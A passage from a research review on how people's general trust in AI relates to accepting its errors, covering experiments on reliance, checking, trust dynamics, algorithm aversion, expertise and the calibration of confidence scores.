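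Differences in the AI's accuracy can partly reconcile these results. If trust mainly makes people readier to accept AI output, its effect on performance should depend on how often the AI is right. The assistant in the puzzle experiments and the advice about faces were both wrong about half the time, and most of the scored emissions figures were wrong, so more trusting people would perform worse. This explanation fits the 1993 result less well, because that result is about how well people detected failures, not how well they performed overall.

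Selective publication could also exaggerate the link, because researchers often add a trust questionnaire to a study about something else and may not report the result if they find no link. Shaw and Nave reduced this risk by registering their hypotheses before collecting data. Beck and colleagues also did this, but predicted only that attitudes would affect performance, not in which direction.

### Why the link may not be causal

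These researchers all compared people who already differed in trust, rather than assigning people a level of trust. Those people probably also differ in other ways that affect how they treat an AI's answers.

People's knowledge of a subject could explain both their trust in AI and their failure to catch its errors. Someone who knows little about emissions accounting has few ways to spot a wrong figure and may think well of a tool that makes up for that. Another possible explanation is the wish to finish a task quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload or explore what a system can do. A person who always looks for the quickest route may use chatbots daily, like them because they save time and skip the checking in an experiment.

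Statistical controls help test some of these explanations. In the emissions task, the link between attitudes and missed errors remained after controlling for the time people spent, which is evidence against simple haste. But researchers can control only for what they have measured well. Beck and colleagues had no group that checked the tables without AI suggestions, so they could not tell whether people with favourable attitudes towards AI would have made more mistakes anyway.

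Carelessness, ignorance and a habit of agreeing should make people accept bad advice from anyone, whereas trust in AI should matter mainly for advice from AI. If attitudes to AI predicted acceptance of AI errors but clearly did not predict acceptance of the same errors from a person, these other explanations would be much weaker. Pearson and colleagues chose a suitable design for this comparison, but their study was too small to show such a difference reliably.

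Jones and colleagues came closest to an experiment on trust by randomly deciding whether a chatbot gave good or bad advice. When people received feedback, the quality of the chatbot's earlier advice had a large effect on whether they followed it later. Differences between the participants cannot explain this effect, because assignment was random. But the effect concerns one chatbot, so it is at most evidence about system trust. People could also follow a chatbot with a good record because the record gives them reason to expect that its next answer will be right, whatever they feel about AI in general.

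A trust score can be useful even if trust isn't what causes people to accept errors. A hospital could use one to identify the staff most likely to miss an AI's errors, provided that the score predicted this well enough. But a training course that tries to protect people by lowering their trust depends on trust being the cause. If the real cause is lack of knowledge, participants would be no better at recognising errors after the course, and they would also reject more correct answers.

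Researchers could try to change general trust directly. For example, they could show a random half of their participants accurate reports of AI failures in several fields, check a few days later whether general trust had fallen, and then observe how both halves used an unfamiliar system. But such reports might also teach people to check answers, which could reduce over-reliance without any change in trust.

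Researchers could also follow the same people for a year, measuring every few months how much they trust automation in general and how many planted errors they accept. If people's trust regularly rose before they began accepting more errors, stable traits such as intelligence could not explain the pattern. Changes in circumstances still could, such as a new job that involves heavy use of AI and leaves little time to check its output.

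## How does general trust turn into uncritical acceptance?

The usual explanation has three steps. People with high general trust expect a new AI system to be accurate, so they feel less need to check its answers and miss more of its errors. Researchers have tested the first step directly. There is less evidence on the other two, and most of it concerns trust in a particular system rather than general trust.

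A simple calculation shows how expectations could affect checking. For someone who weighs costs and benefits, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × q × L > C

Here p is the expected accuracy of the AI, q is the chance that a check would reveal an error, L is the loss from acting on an error, and C is the cost of checking in time and effort. Suppose that an error would cost £10, a check would reveal 70% of errors, and checking takes £1 worth of time. For someone who expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, the expected saving from a check is £1.40, so it is worth doing. If they expect 88% accuracy, the saving falls to 84p, which is less than the cost of the check. Few people do this calculation, but it shows that a difference of eight percentage points in expected accuracy can change whether a sensible person checks.

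### From general trust to expected accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found a difference of about eight points for each point of general trust on a five-point scale. They recruited 240 adults in the United States for three tasks with a simulated AI assistant: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. The researchers scripted the AI to be right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds, and varied the order of the tasks. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

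Participants had rated their general trust in automation beforehand on Körber's scale. At the start of a task, those who scored one point higher on trust expected the AI's accuracy to be 8.4 points higher out of 100, on average (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 11.3). Adjusting for knowledge of AI and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) reduced this difference to 7.3 points. People who knew more about AI also expected it to be more accurate.

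Biswas and colleagues pooled the opening estimates from all three tasks, so two-thirds of them came from people who had already watched the AI succeed and fail at a different task. They describe these estimates as expectations before any feedback, but participants had only gone without feedback on the current task.

Expectations in turn affected behaviour, with each ten points of expected accuracy raising the odds of letting the AI answer by about a fifth. But among people with the same expectations, each point of general trust still predicted 34% higher odds (95% confidence interval 1% to 78%). The 7.3 points of extra expected accuracy would raise the odds by only about 14%, so expected accuracy may account for less than a third of the effect of general trust on delegation. This estimate is imprecise, and because a single rating captures expectations imperfectly, some of their effect would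 be attributed to general trust. Still, the three-step explanation appears to be incomplete.

### From expected accuracy to missed errors

The most direct evidence that trust reduces checking comes from Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with automatic controllers. They monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it. For chatbots, Yazan and colleagues found that prior trust was among the views that affected whether people looked an answer up. Biswas and colleagues did not measure checking.

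Both results concern trust in a particular controller or in chatbots. General trust only weakly predicts how much people say they would monitor automation. A felt need to check is supposed to connect expectations with behaviour, but this has not been tested. People may skip a check because it seems unnecessary, is tedious or never occurs to them, and researchers cannot tell which from a record of who checked.

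The last step, from less checking to more missed errors, is almost true by definition when a check would reveal the error. Often a check would not reveal it, as with the misleading citations in Chanda and colleagues' study and the accounting errors in Beck and colleagues' study. Well-judged trust may not help much either. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment that tracked how people adjusted their trust as an aid's reliability changed. These adjustments did not significantly predict who caught the aid's failures.

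### Does general trust fade with experience?

In 2008, Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen distinguished dispositional trust, a person's general trust in machines, from history-based trust, which people form by using a particular machine. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, cite this work as evidence that general trust still influences people's trust in a system after they have used it. They then tracked how people's trust changed from moment to moment as they used a system.

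Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and later had to pick out the ones they had seen from 40 pairs. For each pair, they chose a picture, saw the recommendation of an automated aid, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Trust changed by these average amounts:

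| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure by the aid changed trust about three times as much as a success did. Trust fell further when people gave up a right answer because of the aid than when they resisted its bad advice, so people seem to forgive an error that did them no harm. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study of machine translation, cites a similar result for face recognition.

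General trust had no detectable effect on the size of these changes, but it did predict people's final trust in the aid. After all 40 rounds, each ten points of general trust, also measured on a scale of 0 to 100, went with 4.5 points more trust in the aid. Ten points of extra reliability went with 13 points more, so people learned a good deal from the aid's performance.

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why similar reactions preserve the gap. Under the version that Biswas and colleagues used, each outcome should move expectations by

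change = (outcome − expected accuracy) ÷ (n + t)

The outcome is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of outcomes seen so far, and n is the weight of the starting expectation, counted as a number of imagined past outcomes. After an error, someone who expected 90% accuracy should lower their expectation by 90 ÷ (n + t), and someone who expected 70% should lower theirs by 70 ÷ (n + t). After a right answer, the first should rise by 10 ÷ (n + t) and the second by 30 ÷ (n + t). The two expectations converge in both cases. If trusting people react no more strongly to failures than others do, that convergence doesn't happen. However, Yang and colleagues measured trust rather than expected accuracy, and their sample of 75 could be too small to detect a modest difference.

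Biswas and colleagues found that convergence was slow. They calculated each participant's n by asking what that person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Participants then adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. For example, two people who are two points apart on the trust scale start about 17 points apart in expected accuracy. If n is 10 for both, ten outcomes should halve the gap to about 8 points, but at half speed about 13 points would remain.

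Biswas and colleagues also report that people's impressions of the AI carry over from one task to the next. For each additional ten points of accuracy people expected from the AI at the end of one task, they expected three more at the start of the next. Most of this seems to come from lasting differences between people. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the increase fell from three points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Some carryover is probably real, because people expected about five points more accuracy at the start of a task after seeing the AI get 90% right than after seeing it get 30% right. But some people evidently expect more of an AI regardless of how well it has just performed, as the idea of general trust implies.

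An experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, described by Zhang and colleagues, shows that a starting expectation can persist despite experience, even when it doesn't come from personality. The experimenters told people that an aid in a simulated warehouse was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, but it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups told 60% or 75% went on to underestimate its reliability, while the group told 90% estimated it more accurately.

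Some people's trust does not follow the average pattern. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted 130 users of an automated threat detector into "Bayesian decision makers", "disbelievers" and "oscillators". In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, average trust ratings did not change reliably over the session.

### The perfect automation schema and hidden errors

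*Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* describes the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines work flawlessly, as common among people who have not yet seen a system perform. It gives the example of early ChatGPT users who trusted citations that ChatGPT had invented. According to the theory, such people lose trust sharply when they see an error, because it contradicts this belief.

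Trust can recover from such a fall, though not always fully. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that drivers' trust in an automated car dipped after a malfunction and then returned with use. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* found that people gave less weight to an adviser's estimates when it became less accurate. Once its accuracy returned, they gave them more weight again, but not as much as at the start.

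It is uncertain whether people with high general trust lose the most trust after an error. They tend to share the schema's high expectations but are no more likely than others to think that one error means a machine is broken. Zhang and colleagues cite a simulated X-ray task in which people with high expectations of automation responded more strongly to changes in its reliability, but Yang and colleagues found no such difference between people with high and low general trust. Biswas and colleagues suggest that highly trusting users may dismiss early mistakes as anomalies, which is the opposite of what the schema predicts.

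These experiments made errors easy to discover, because participants received feedback after each round or could work out when the aid had failed. A chatbot's errors are often fluent and go unnoticed, and users count an unnoticed error as a success. In Yang and colleagues' results, a success added about 1.6 points of trust on average and a failure removed about 4.3. An AI that is right only 60% of the time would therefore lose about 0.8 points of trust per answer if users saw every error. If they discovered one error in ten and took the rest as correct, it would gain about 1.4 points per answer. Trust cannot rise indefinitely, so these figures indicate only the direction of change.

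People who check less discover fewer errors. Suppose two people each ask a chatbot 200 questions and it gets ten wrong. If a check always reveals an error, someone who checks half of the answers will find about five. Someone who checks one answer in twenty will probably find one or none, and so will have little reason to check more. General trust could sustain itself this way for years. Experiments that give everyone the same feedback prevent this, so they may underestimate how long general trust matters. A long-term study that recorded both checking and discovered errors could test whether this happens.

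If errors are rare and hidden, the schema therefore predicts that people will over-rely on automation for long periods and occasionally stop relying on it abruptly. A lawyer might accept a chatbot's answers for months, then discover one invented case and stop using it even for proofreading.

### Trust, self-confidence or saved effort?

Lee and Moray proposed that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job themselves. In Lee's dissertation, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 61% to 87% of the variation in operators' use of the automatic controllers. The biases, lasting preferences for automatic or manual control, matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. As in Biswas and colleagues' study, people's general attitudes seem to have influenced their behaviour in addition to their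 views of the particular system.

Habit may explain some of the model's success, because behaviour that seldom changes is easy to predict from past behaviour. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use* that Lee and Moray's operators rarely switched between automatic and manual control, even after a failure.

The newer data fit Lee and Moray's account well. If only the difference between trust and self-confidence matters, the two should have equal and opposite effects. In Biswas and colleagues' analysis of the log odds of delegation, the coefficient was 1.92 for expected accuracy and −1.54 for self-confidence, and the difference in size was well within the margin of error. Lee and Moray's account would also explain why general trust does not lead to over-reliance everywhere. A trusting accountant may accept a chatbot's answer about visas but still check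 its answer about tax.

People may also accept an AI's answer because it saves them mental effort. Dzindolet and colleagues support this with experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in about 200 photographs, each shown for less than a second. When an automated aid gave its verdict first, students answered wrongly 27% of the time if the aid was wrong and 13% if it was right. In other experiments, students gave their own answers before seeing the aid's, then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own.

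By then the students had done the work, so relying on the aid would not have saved them any. But the experiments differed in other ways too. The first measured individual answers, while the later ones measured a single choice between two records. In one of the later experiments, nearly a quarter of the students also gave as a reason that they trusted the aid less than themselves, which closely matches Lee and Moray's account.

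Low effort can look like high trust. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the paper that introduced the revised complacency scale, notes that a heavy workload can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. In an experiment on sorting shapes, Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 students because their accuracy on hard items fell below 50% when a usually reliable aid was wrong. Each item had only two possible answers, so these students must have followed most of the aid's wrong advice on those items. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged, but they may have trusted the aid. The cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave describe could also come from either low effort or high trust.

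In the checking formula, trust acts through expected accuracy (p), which is separate from the effort of checking (C), so an experiment could vary the two independently. Researchers could give a random half of participants good reason to expect 95% accuracy and the other half good reason to expect 70%. Half of each group could check an answer with one click, while the rest would have to search a long document. If only expected accuracy matters, the group expecting 95% should check less, and the long search should make no difference. If only effort matters, the long search should reduce checking equally in both groups, and many people should accept answers they consider doubtful.

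The same experiment could show how general trust affects how often people check AI output. If the effect comes from how accurate people expect the output to be, trusting and sceptical people who expect the same accuracy should check equally often. If general trust partly reflects a wish to avoid effort, trusting people should check less often than others mainly when checking takes a lot of effort.

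## When is trust an advantage, and which other traits matter?

People who readily accept AI output adopt more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones. Küper and colleagues found both effects in the same group of dermatologists. Whether trust helps or harms people overall depends on how often the AI is right and how much damage its errors do.

### Both sides of trust among dermatologists

After rating the 24 skin lesions, the doctors answered five questions about how much they trusted the AI. Doctors who scored one point higher on the five-point scale switched from a wrong first answer to right advice about five percentage points more often, and from a right first answer to wrong advice about seven points more often. Starting from the group's average rates, that means a rise from 10% to 15% for right advice and from 14% to 21% for wrong advice.

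In both cases the odds of switching rise by about 60%. This would be expected if trusting doctors were more willing to take any advice but no worse at judging it. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different images and the reported effects are heavily rounded.

Trust explains much less of the difference between doctors than the paper reports. Küper and colleagues write that it explained 24.1% of the variance in switching to right advice and 21% of the variance in holding out against wrong advice. In a regression with one predictor, the share of variance explained (R²) follows from the F statistic and its second number of degrees of freedom:

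R² = F ÷ (F + degrees of freedom)

The F values were 13.9 and 10.2, with 222 degrees of freedom, which correspond to about 6% and 4% of the variance explained. The square roots of these shares are 0.24 and 0.21, so the paper seems to have printed R instead of R². Some of the unexplained variance is noise, since the average doctor had fewer than three chances to abandon a right answer for wrong advice.

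The questionnaire also measured general trust, using six statements such as "Technology is reliable". Doctors who scored higher on these trusted this AI more. Through their trust in the AI, each extra point of general trust was associated with 2.5 percentage points more switching to right advice and 3 percentage points more switching to wrong advice, which are small effects. The doctors rated both kinds of trust only after using the AI, which may have affected their answers.

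On balance, trust helped a little in this experiment. The average doctor had 6.2 chances to replace a wrong answer with right advice and 2.6 chances to replace a right answer with wrong advice. Over 24 images, a doctor with one more point of trust would therefore gain about 0.31 right answers and lose about 0.18. This small net gain depends on the AI's accuracy, which was 79%. If the doctors reacted the same way to a worse system, trust would do net harm once accuracy fell below roughly 70%.

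### The break-even point

Users A and B, the two invented users who follow 80% and 40% of wrong answers, show how the balance shifts with the AI's accuracy, p. On two-option questions, where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, their scores are:

A's score = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

B's score = 0.75p + 0.60(1 − p) = 0.60 + 0.15p

The scores are equal when 0.60p = 0.40, so the break-even point is p = 2/3. The sceptical user B does better below that point, and the trusting user A does better above it. The table shows their mistakes in 10,000 answers.

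| AI accuracy | A: wrong answers accepted | A: right answers rejected | A: all mistakes | B: wrong answers accepted | B: right answers rejected | B: all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3,200 | 300 | 3,500 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 3,100 |
| 95% | 400 | 475 | 875 | 200 | 2,375 | 2,575 |
| 99% | 80 | 495 | 575 | 40 | 2,475 | 2,515 |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, A scores 91% and B scores 74%. But A accepts twice as many of the AI's errors as B, at this and every other level of accuracy. An experiment that reported only accepted errors would make A look like the user who needs help, although B makes almost three times as many mistakes overall.

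A would score even higher, 95%, by accepting every answer. Once the AI is right more than 80% of the time, A rejects more right answers than wrong ones, so A's own judgment lowers the score. As AI becomes more accurate, a moderately skilled checker adds less on average and has less reason to keep checking.

Averages treat all mistakes as equally bad, and often they aren't. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A accepts an extra 40% of the wrong answers and B rejects an extra 20% of the right ones, so A comes out ahead only if

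p ÷ (1 − p) > 2k

If k is 1, the break-even accuracy is again two-thirds. It rises to 95.2% if k is 10, and to 99.5% if k is 100. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together loses ten minutes if they doubt a correct "yes" and ring a pharmacist, but could end up in hospital if they accept a wrong one. For a question like that, B's caution is worth the extra time even with a very accurate AI.

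The calculation also assumes that the AI's accuracy doesn't change how A or B behaves, which is doubtful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If A came to accept 95% of the wrong answers from the 95%-accurate AI, A would accept 475 errors in 10,000 answers instead of 400. A would still score far higher than B, but would catch only 25 of the AI's 500 errors.

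On open questions, someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. If A and B find it only half the time after rejecting a wrong answer, the break-even point drops from two-thirds to a half. Scepticism is therefore more useful to people who have another way to find the answer.

### Distrust and rejected good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment, even when there is evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Küper and colleagues gave the dermatologists such evidence by telling them at the start that the AI was right about 80% of the time. The doctors were right in 64% of cases on their own and in 65% after seeing the AI's advice.

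Doctors kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice in 1,245 cases and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 82. Some of the 1,245 cases involved undecided doctors, but even allowing for that, this group missed far more correct diagnoses through under-reliance than through over-reliance.

Ignoring a correct system can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

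Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images with AI advice, the public switched to wrong advice in 9% of rounds, compared with 4% for cadets. The public failed to switch to right advice in 45% of rounds, compared with 44% for cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

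The 45% probably overstates the aversion. The analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the person already agreed with the AI, because the number of rounds is about what that would produce. Someone who already agreed with right advice had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected it. The results for wrong advice are more informative. Cadets changed about 8% of their answers to match the AI's wrong advice, and the public changed about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

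People with low trust can still follow bad advice. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) asked 694 people in France who screen job applications to choose between two candidates for a human resources post. One candidate fitted the job description exactly and the other was clearly less suitable. Participants saw a recommendation from an algorithm, a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency, or no recommendation. Half of the recommendations favoured the stronger candidate and half favoured the weaker one.

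Participants rated the algorithm's recommendation as less trustworthy than the human expert's, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. It didn't detectably help them when it was right, as the gap between their scores for the two candidates hardly changed. But they followed it when it was wrong. The weaker candidate was the first choice of 36% of participants who saw no recommendation, 40% of those who saw a human expert recommend that candidate, and 55% of those who saw the algorithm do so.

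The participants who said they distrusted the algorithm still let it sway them in the wrong direction, so this isn't a clear case of algorithm aversion. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that they may have assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed. Their stated distrust had the drawbacks of scepticism but didn't protect them from bad advice, as scepticism usually would.

### Need for cognition and intelligence

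Some of the apparent effect of trust could be due to other traits, such as a dislike of hard thinking. In the puzzle experiments, Shaw and Nave therefore used five statements to measure need for cognition (how much a person enjoys hard thinking) and a two-minute test to measure fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

Need for cognition and intelligence both offered some protection against over-reliance. In the pooled data, the odds ratio between puzzles where the AI was right and puzzles where it was wrong was multiplied by 0.83 for each extra standard deviation of need for cognition (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98) and by 0.69 for each extra standard deviation of intelligence (0.57 to 0.83). Trust had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, multiplying the ratio by 2.81.

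The effects look stronger among people who had opened the chat and received a wrong answer. In this group, each extra standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds of surrender by 0.46, and each extra standard deviation in intelligence multiplied them by 0.37. But this analysis compared people who surrendered with people who solved the puzzle, so the figures partly reflect that more intelligent and more thoughtful people solve more puzzles.

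Intelligence and trust seem to affect reliance on AI differently. In Study 1, more intelligent participants were much less likely to follow wrong answers after opening the chat, with the odds multiplied by 0.23 for each standard deviation increase in intelligence. In Study 2, which analysed right and wrong answers together, intelligence had no detectable effect on following answers, while trust had a large effect. These results are consistent with intelligence helping people tell right answers from wrong ones and trust making them readier to accept both.

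Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, may matter earlier, when people decide whether to ask the AI. In Study 1, participants with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often. Once participants had opened it, the trait's effect on whether they followed a wrong answer was unclear (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.51).

The dermatologists saw the AI's advice on every image, so they had no such decision to make, and their need for cognition had no detectable effect on their trust or on their use of advice. Another explanation, from Küper and colleagues, is that a rating without reasons gave thoughtful doctors little to think about.

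### Expertise

In this study, more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. Through lower trust, each additional year of practice was associated with about 0.1 percentage points less switching to the AI's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, or about three points over a thirty-year career. Yet experienced dermatologists were not reliably more accurate than less experienced ones, either before or after seeing the advice.

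*Stuck on Suggestions* found a similar decline in reliance among 28 pathology experts. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Reliance was scored from 0 (estimate unchanged) to 1 (AI's estimate fully adopted) and averaged 0.51. It was 0.06 lower for each step up in experience, so experts with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI, though this result was borderline (p = 0.050). Both results come from a single statistical model that included both traits.

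The pathology study did not measure trust, so it cannot show whether experience lowers reliance by lowering trust, as it seemed to among the dermatologists. It also counted reliance on the AI whether the AI was right or wrong. Experts moved their estimates to the AI's side of a threshold that matters for genetic testing 67 times, and 38 of those moves were mistakes. Some of these moves would have happened without the AI, because people rarely give the same estimate twice.

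Among the recruiters, however, participants with more experience and heavier caseloads were more likely to choose the weaker candidate when the algorithm recommended that person. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux mark this result as statistically significant, but the coefficient of 0.361 and standard error of 0.187 give a p-value of about 0.054. Years in a job are also a crude measure of skill, because a recruiter can screen applications for a decade without finding out which of the rejected candidates would have done well.

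### Knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, first used the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index of AI background. The predicted chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of this index, peaked at 25% near the middle and fell to 16% at the top.

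They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. On this view, people with some background have learned that AI can do impressive things but not where it fails. The rising part of the curve also fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people who knew more about AI expected it to be more accurate.

However, the curve is weak evidence about over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn counted changes towards right and wrong advice together, so the low figure at the top of the index could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both. Few participants were at the top of the index, since only 25 answered both questions in the knowledge quiz correctly.

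A separate analysis measured how often people's answers improved when they changed them. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. Half of the advice was right, so chance would produce roughly 50%. The increase suggests that knowledge of AI may help people judge its advice, at least when they doubt their own ability.

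### Which traits hold up together?

Researchers have to enter trust and another trait into the same model to find out whether trust merely reflects that trait. Küper and colleagues planned to do this with general trust, medical experience, need for cognition and two measures of ease with technology. The combined model fitted the data poorly, so they tested each trait separately instead. Their results therefore cannot show whether general trust would still matter among doctors with equal experience.

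Biswas and colleagues adjusted for two of the competing explanations, knowledge of AI and need for cognition, and general trust kept most of its effect on expected accuracy. The recruiters' general trust in automated systems also remained the strongest predictor of their trust in the algorithm's recommendation when the model included expertise, self-confidence and personality. But both outcomes are beliefs about an AI and don't show whether people accepted its errors.

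Models of people's behaviour give less evidence that trust is an advantage. Kahn and colleagues predicted whether people would follow wrong AI advice from their attitudes to AI, AI background, practice score, age, sex and whether they were cadets. Only being a cadet made a detectable difference. The odds ratio for attitudes to AI was close to 1, the value for no association, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.86 to 1.35.

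The attitude questions included whether AI is exciting or sinister, so they measure trust only loosely. Why the cadets did better is also unclear. They had military training, but they also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and scored 77% in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for the practice score removes only part of that difference in skill.

Among the recruiters, trust in the algorithm's recommendation did not reliably predict choosing the weaker candidate once the model included expertise, personality and confidence. More conscientious participants were less likely to make that choice. In Horowitz and Kahn's models that included AI background, people with more positive attitudes to AI changed their answers slightly less often, if a higher attitude score means a more positive attitude, as its name suggests. The effect was statistically significant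 in only one of the four versions.

The puzzle experiments provide the best case for trust. Shaw and Nave do not state whether their pooled model included trust, need for cognition and intelligence together. If it tested them one at a time, the weak correlations between the traits limit how much a joint model could change. The strongest negative correlation in Study 1 was −0.19. Treating the logarithms of the odds ratios like ordinary regression coefficients gives a rough idea of the worst case:

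- If trust and intelligence had that correlation, the figure for trust would fall from 2.81 to about 2.7, and the figure for intelligence would weaken from 0.69 to about 0.83.
- If trust and need for cognition had that correlation, trust would again keep most of its effect, while the figure for need for cognition would go from 0.83 to about 1, which means no effect.

Trust is therefore unlikely to be a proxy for either trait in these experiments, although need for cognition could partly be a proxy for trust. The puzzles require almost no specialist knowledge, so they can't show whether trust is a proxy for expertise. None of the other experiments included general trust, subject knowledge and acceptance of wrong answers in the same model.

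## Do confidence scores help users reject wrong answers?

A confidence score is a number shown with an AI output that gives the chance that the output is right. In experiments, scores have rarely made people's final decisions more accurate, though people do follow an AI more when its score is high and less when it is low. High scores can also lead people to accept more wrong answers. In principle, people could use scores to keep the benefits of trust and avoid most of its harms, by accepting answers marked 95% and checking answers marked 60%.

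### Where the numbers come from

A classifier is a system that sorts things into categories. It usually computes a probability for each category, and its confidence score is the probability of the category it chooses. A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these token probabilities to score answers to multiple-choice questions. They took the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For questions without listed options, they had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score.

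Another way to calculate a confidence score is to ask the model the same question many times. If 18 of 20 answers agree, the score is 90%. This measures consistency, so a model that has firmly learned a false fact will get a high score for repeating it.

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found these numbers less accurate than probabilities read from inside the model. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the task and setting.

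Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable confidence scores are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive systems. A single score for a paragraph with five claims also doesn't show which claim is doubtful.

### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far scores fall short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by score, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

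ECE = sum over bins of (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. In this invented example, an AI answers 100 questions:

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

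The ECE is 0.05 + 0 + 0.03 = 0.08. Comparing the average score (76%) with the overall accuracy (74%) would miss most of this error. But the ECE doesn't show whether each gap is due to overconfidence or underconfidence, which matters for over-reliance. The AI is overconfident in the top bin, where ten answers with a score of 90% are wrong instead of the expected five.

### Why calibration is not enough

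A confidence score helps users catch errors only if it is lower on wrong answers than on right ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a score of 60% to every answer. The score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong.

Researchers measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the answers perfectly. Steyvers and colleagues found values between 0.75 and 0.78 for three language models. Yona and colleagues report that published values for factual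 questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Many of these figures come from older models such as GPT-4, so current ones may do better.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and gives half of its answers a score of 95% and the other half 65%, both calibrated. The AUC is about 0.73. In 100 answers, an average of 17.5 of the 20 errors will have the lower score, which narrows the search for errors considerably. But so will 32.5 right answers, so a user who rejected everything marked 65% would lose almost two right answers for each error avoided.

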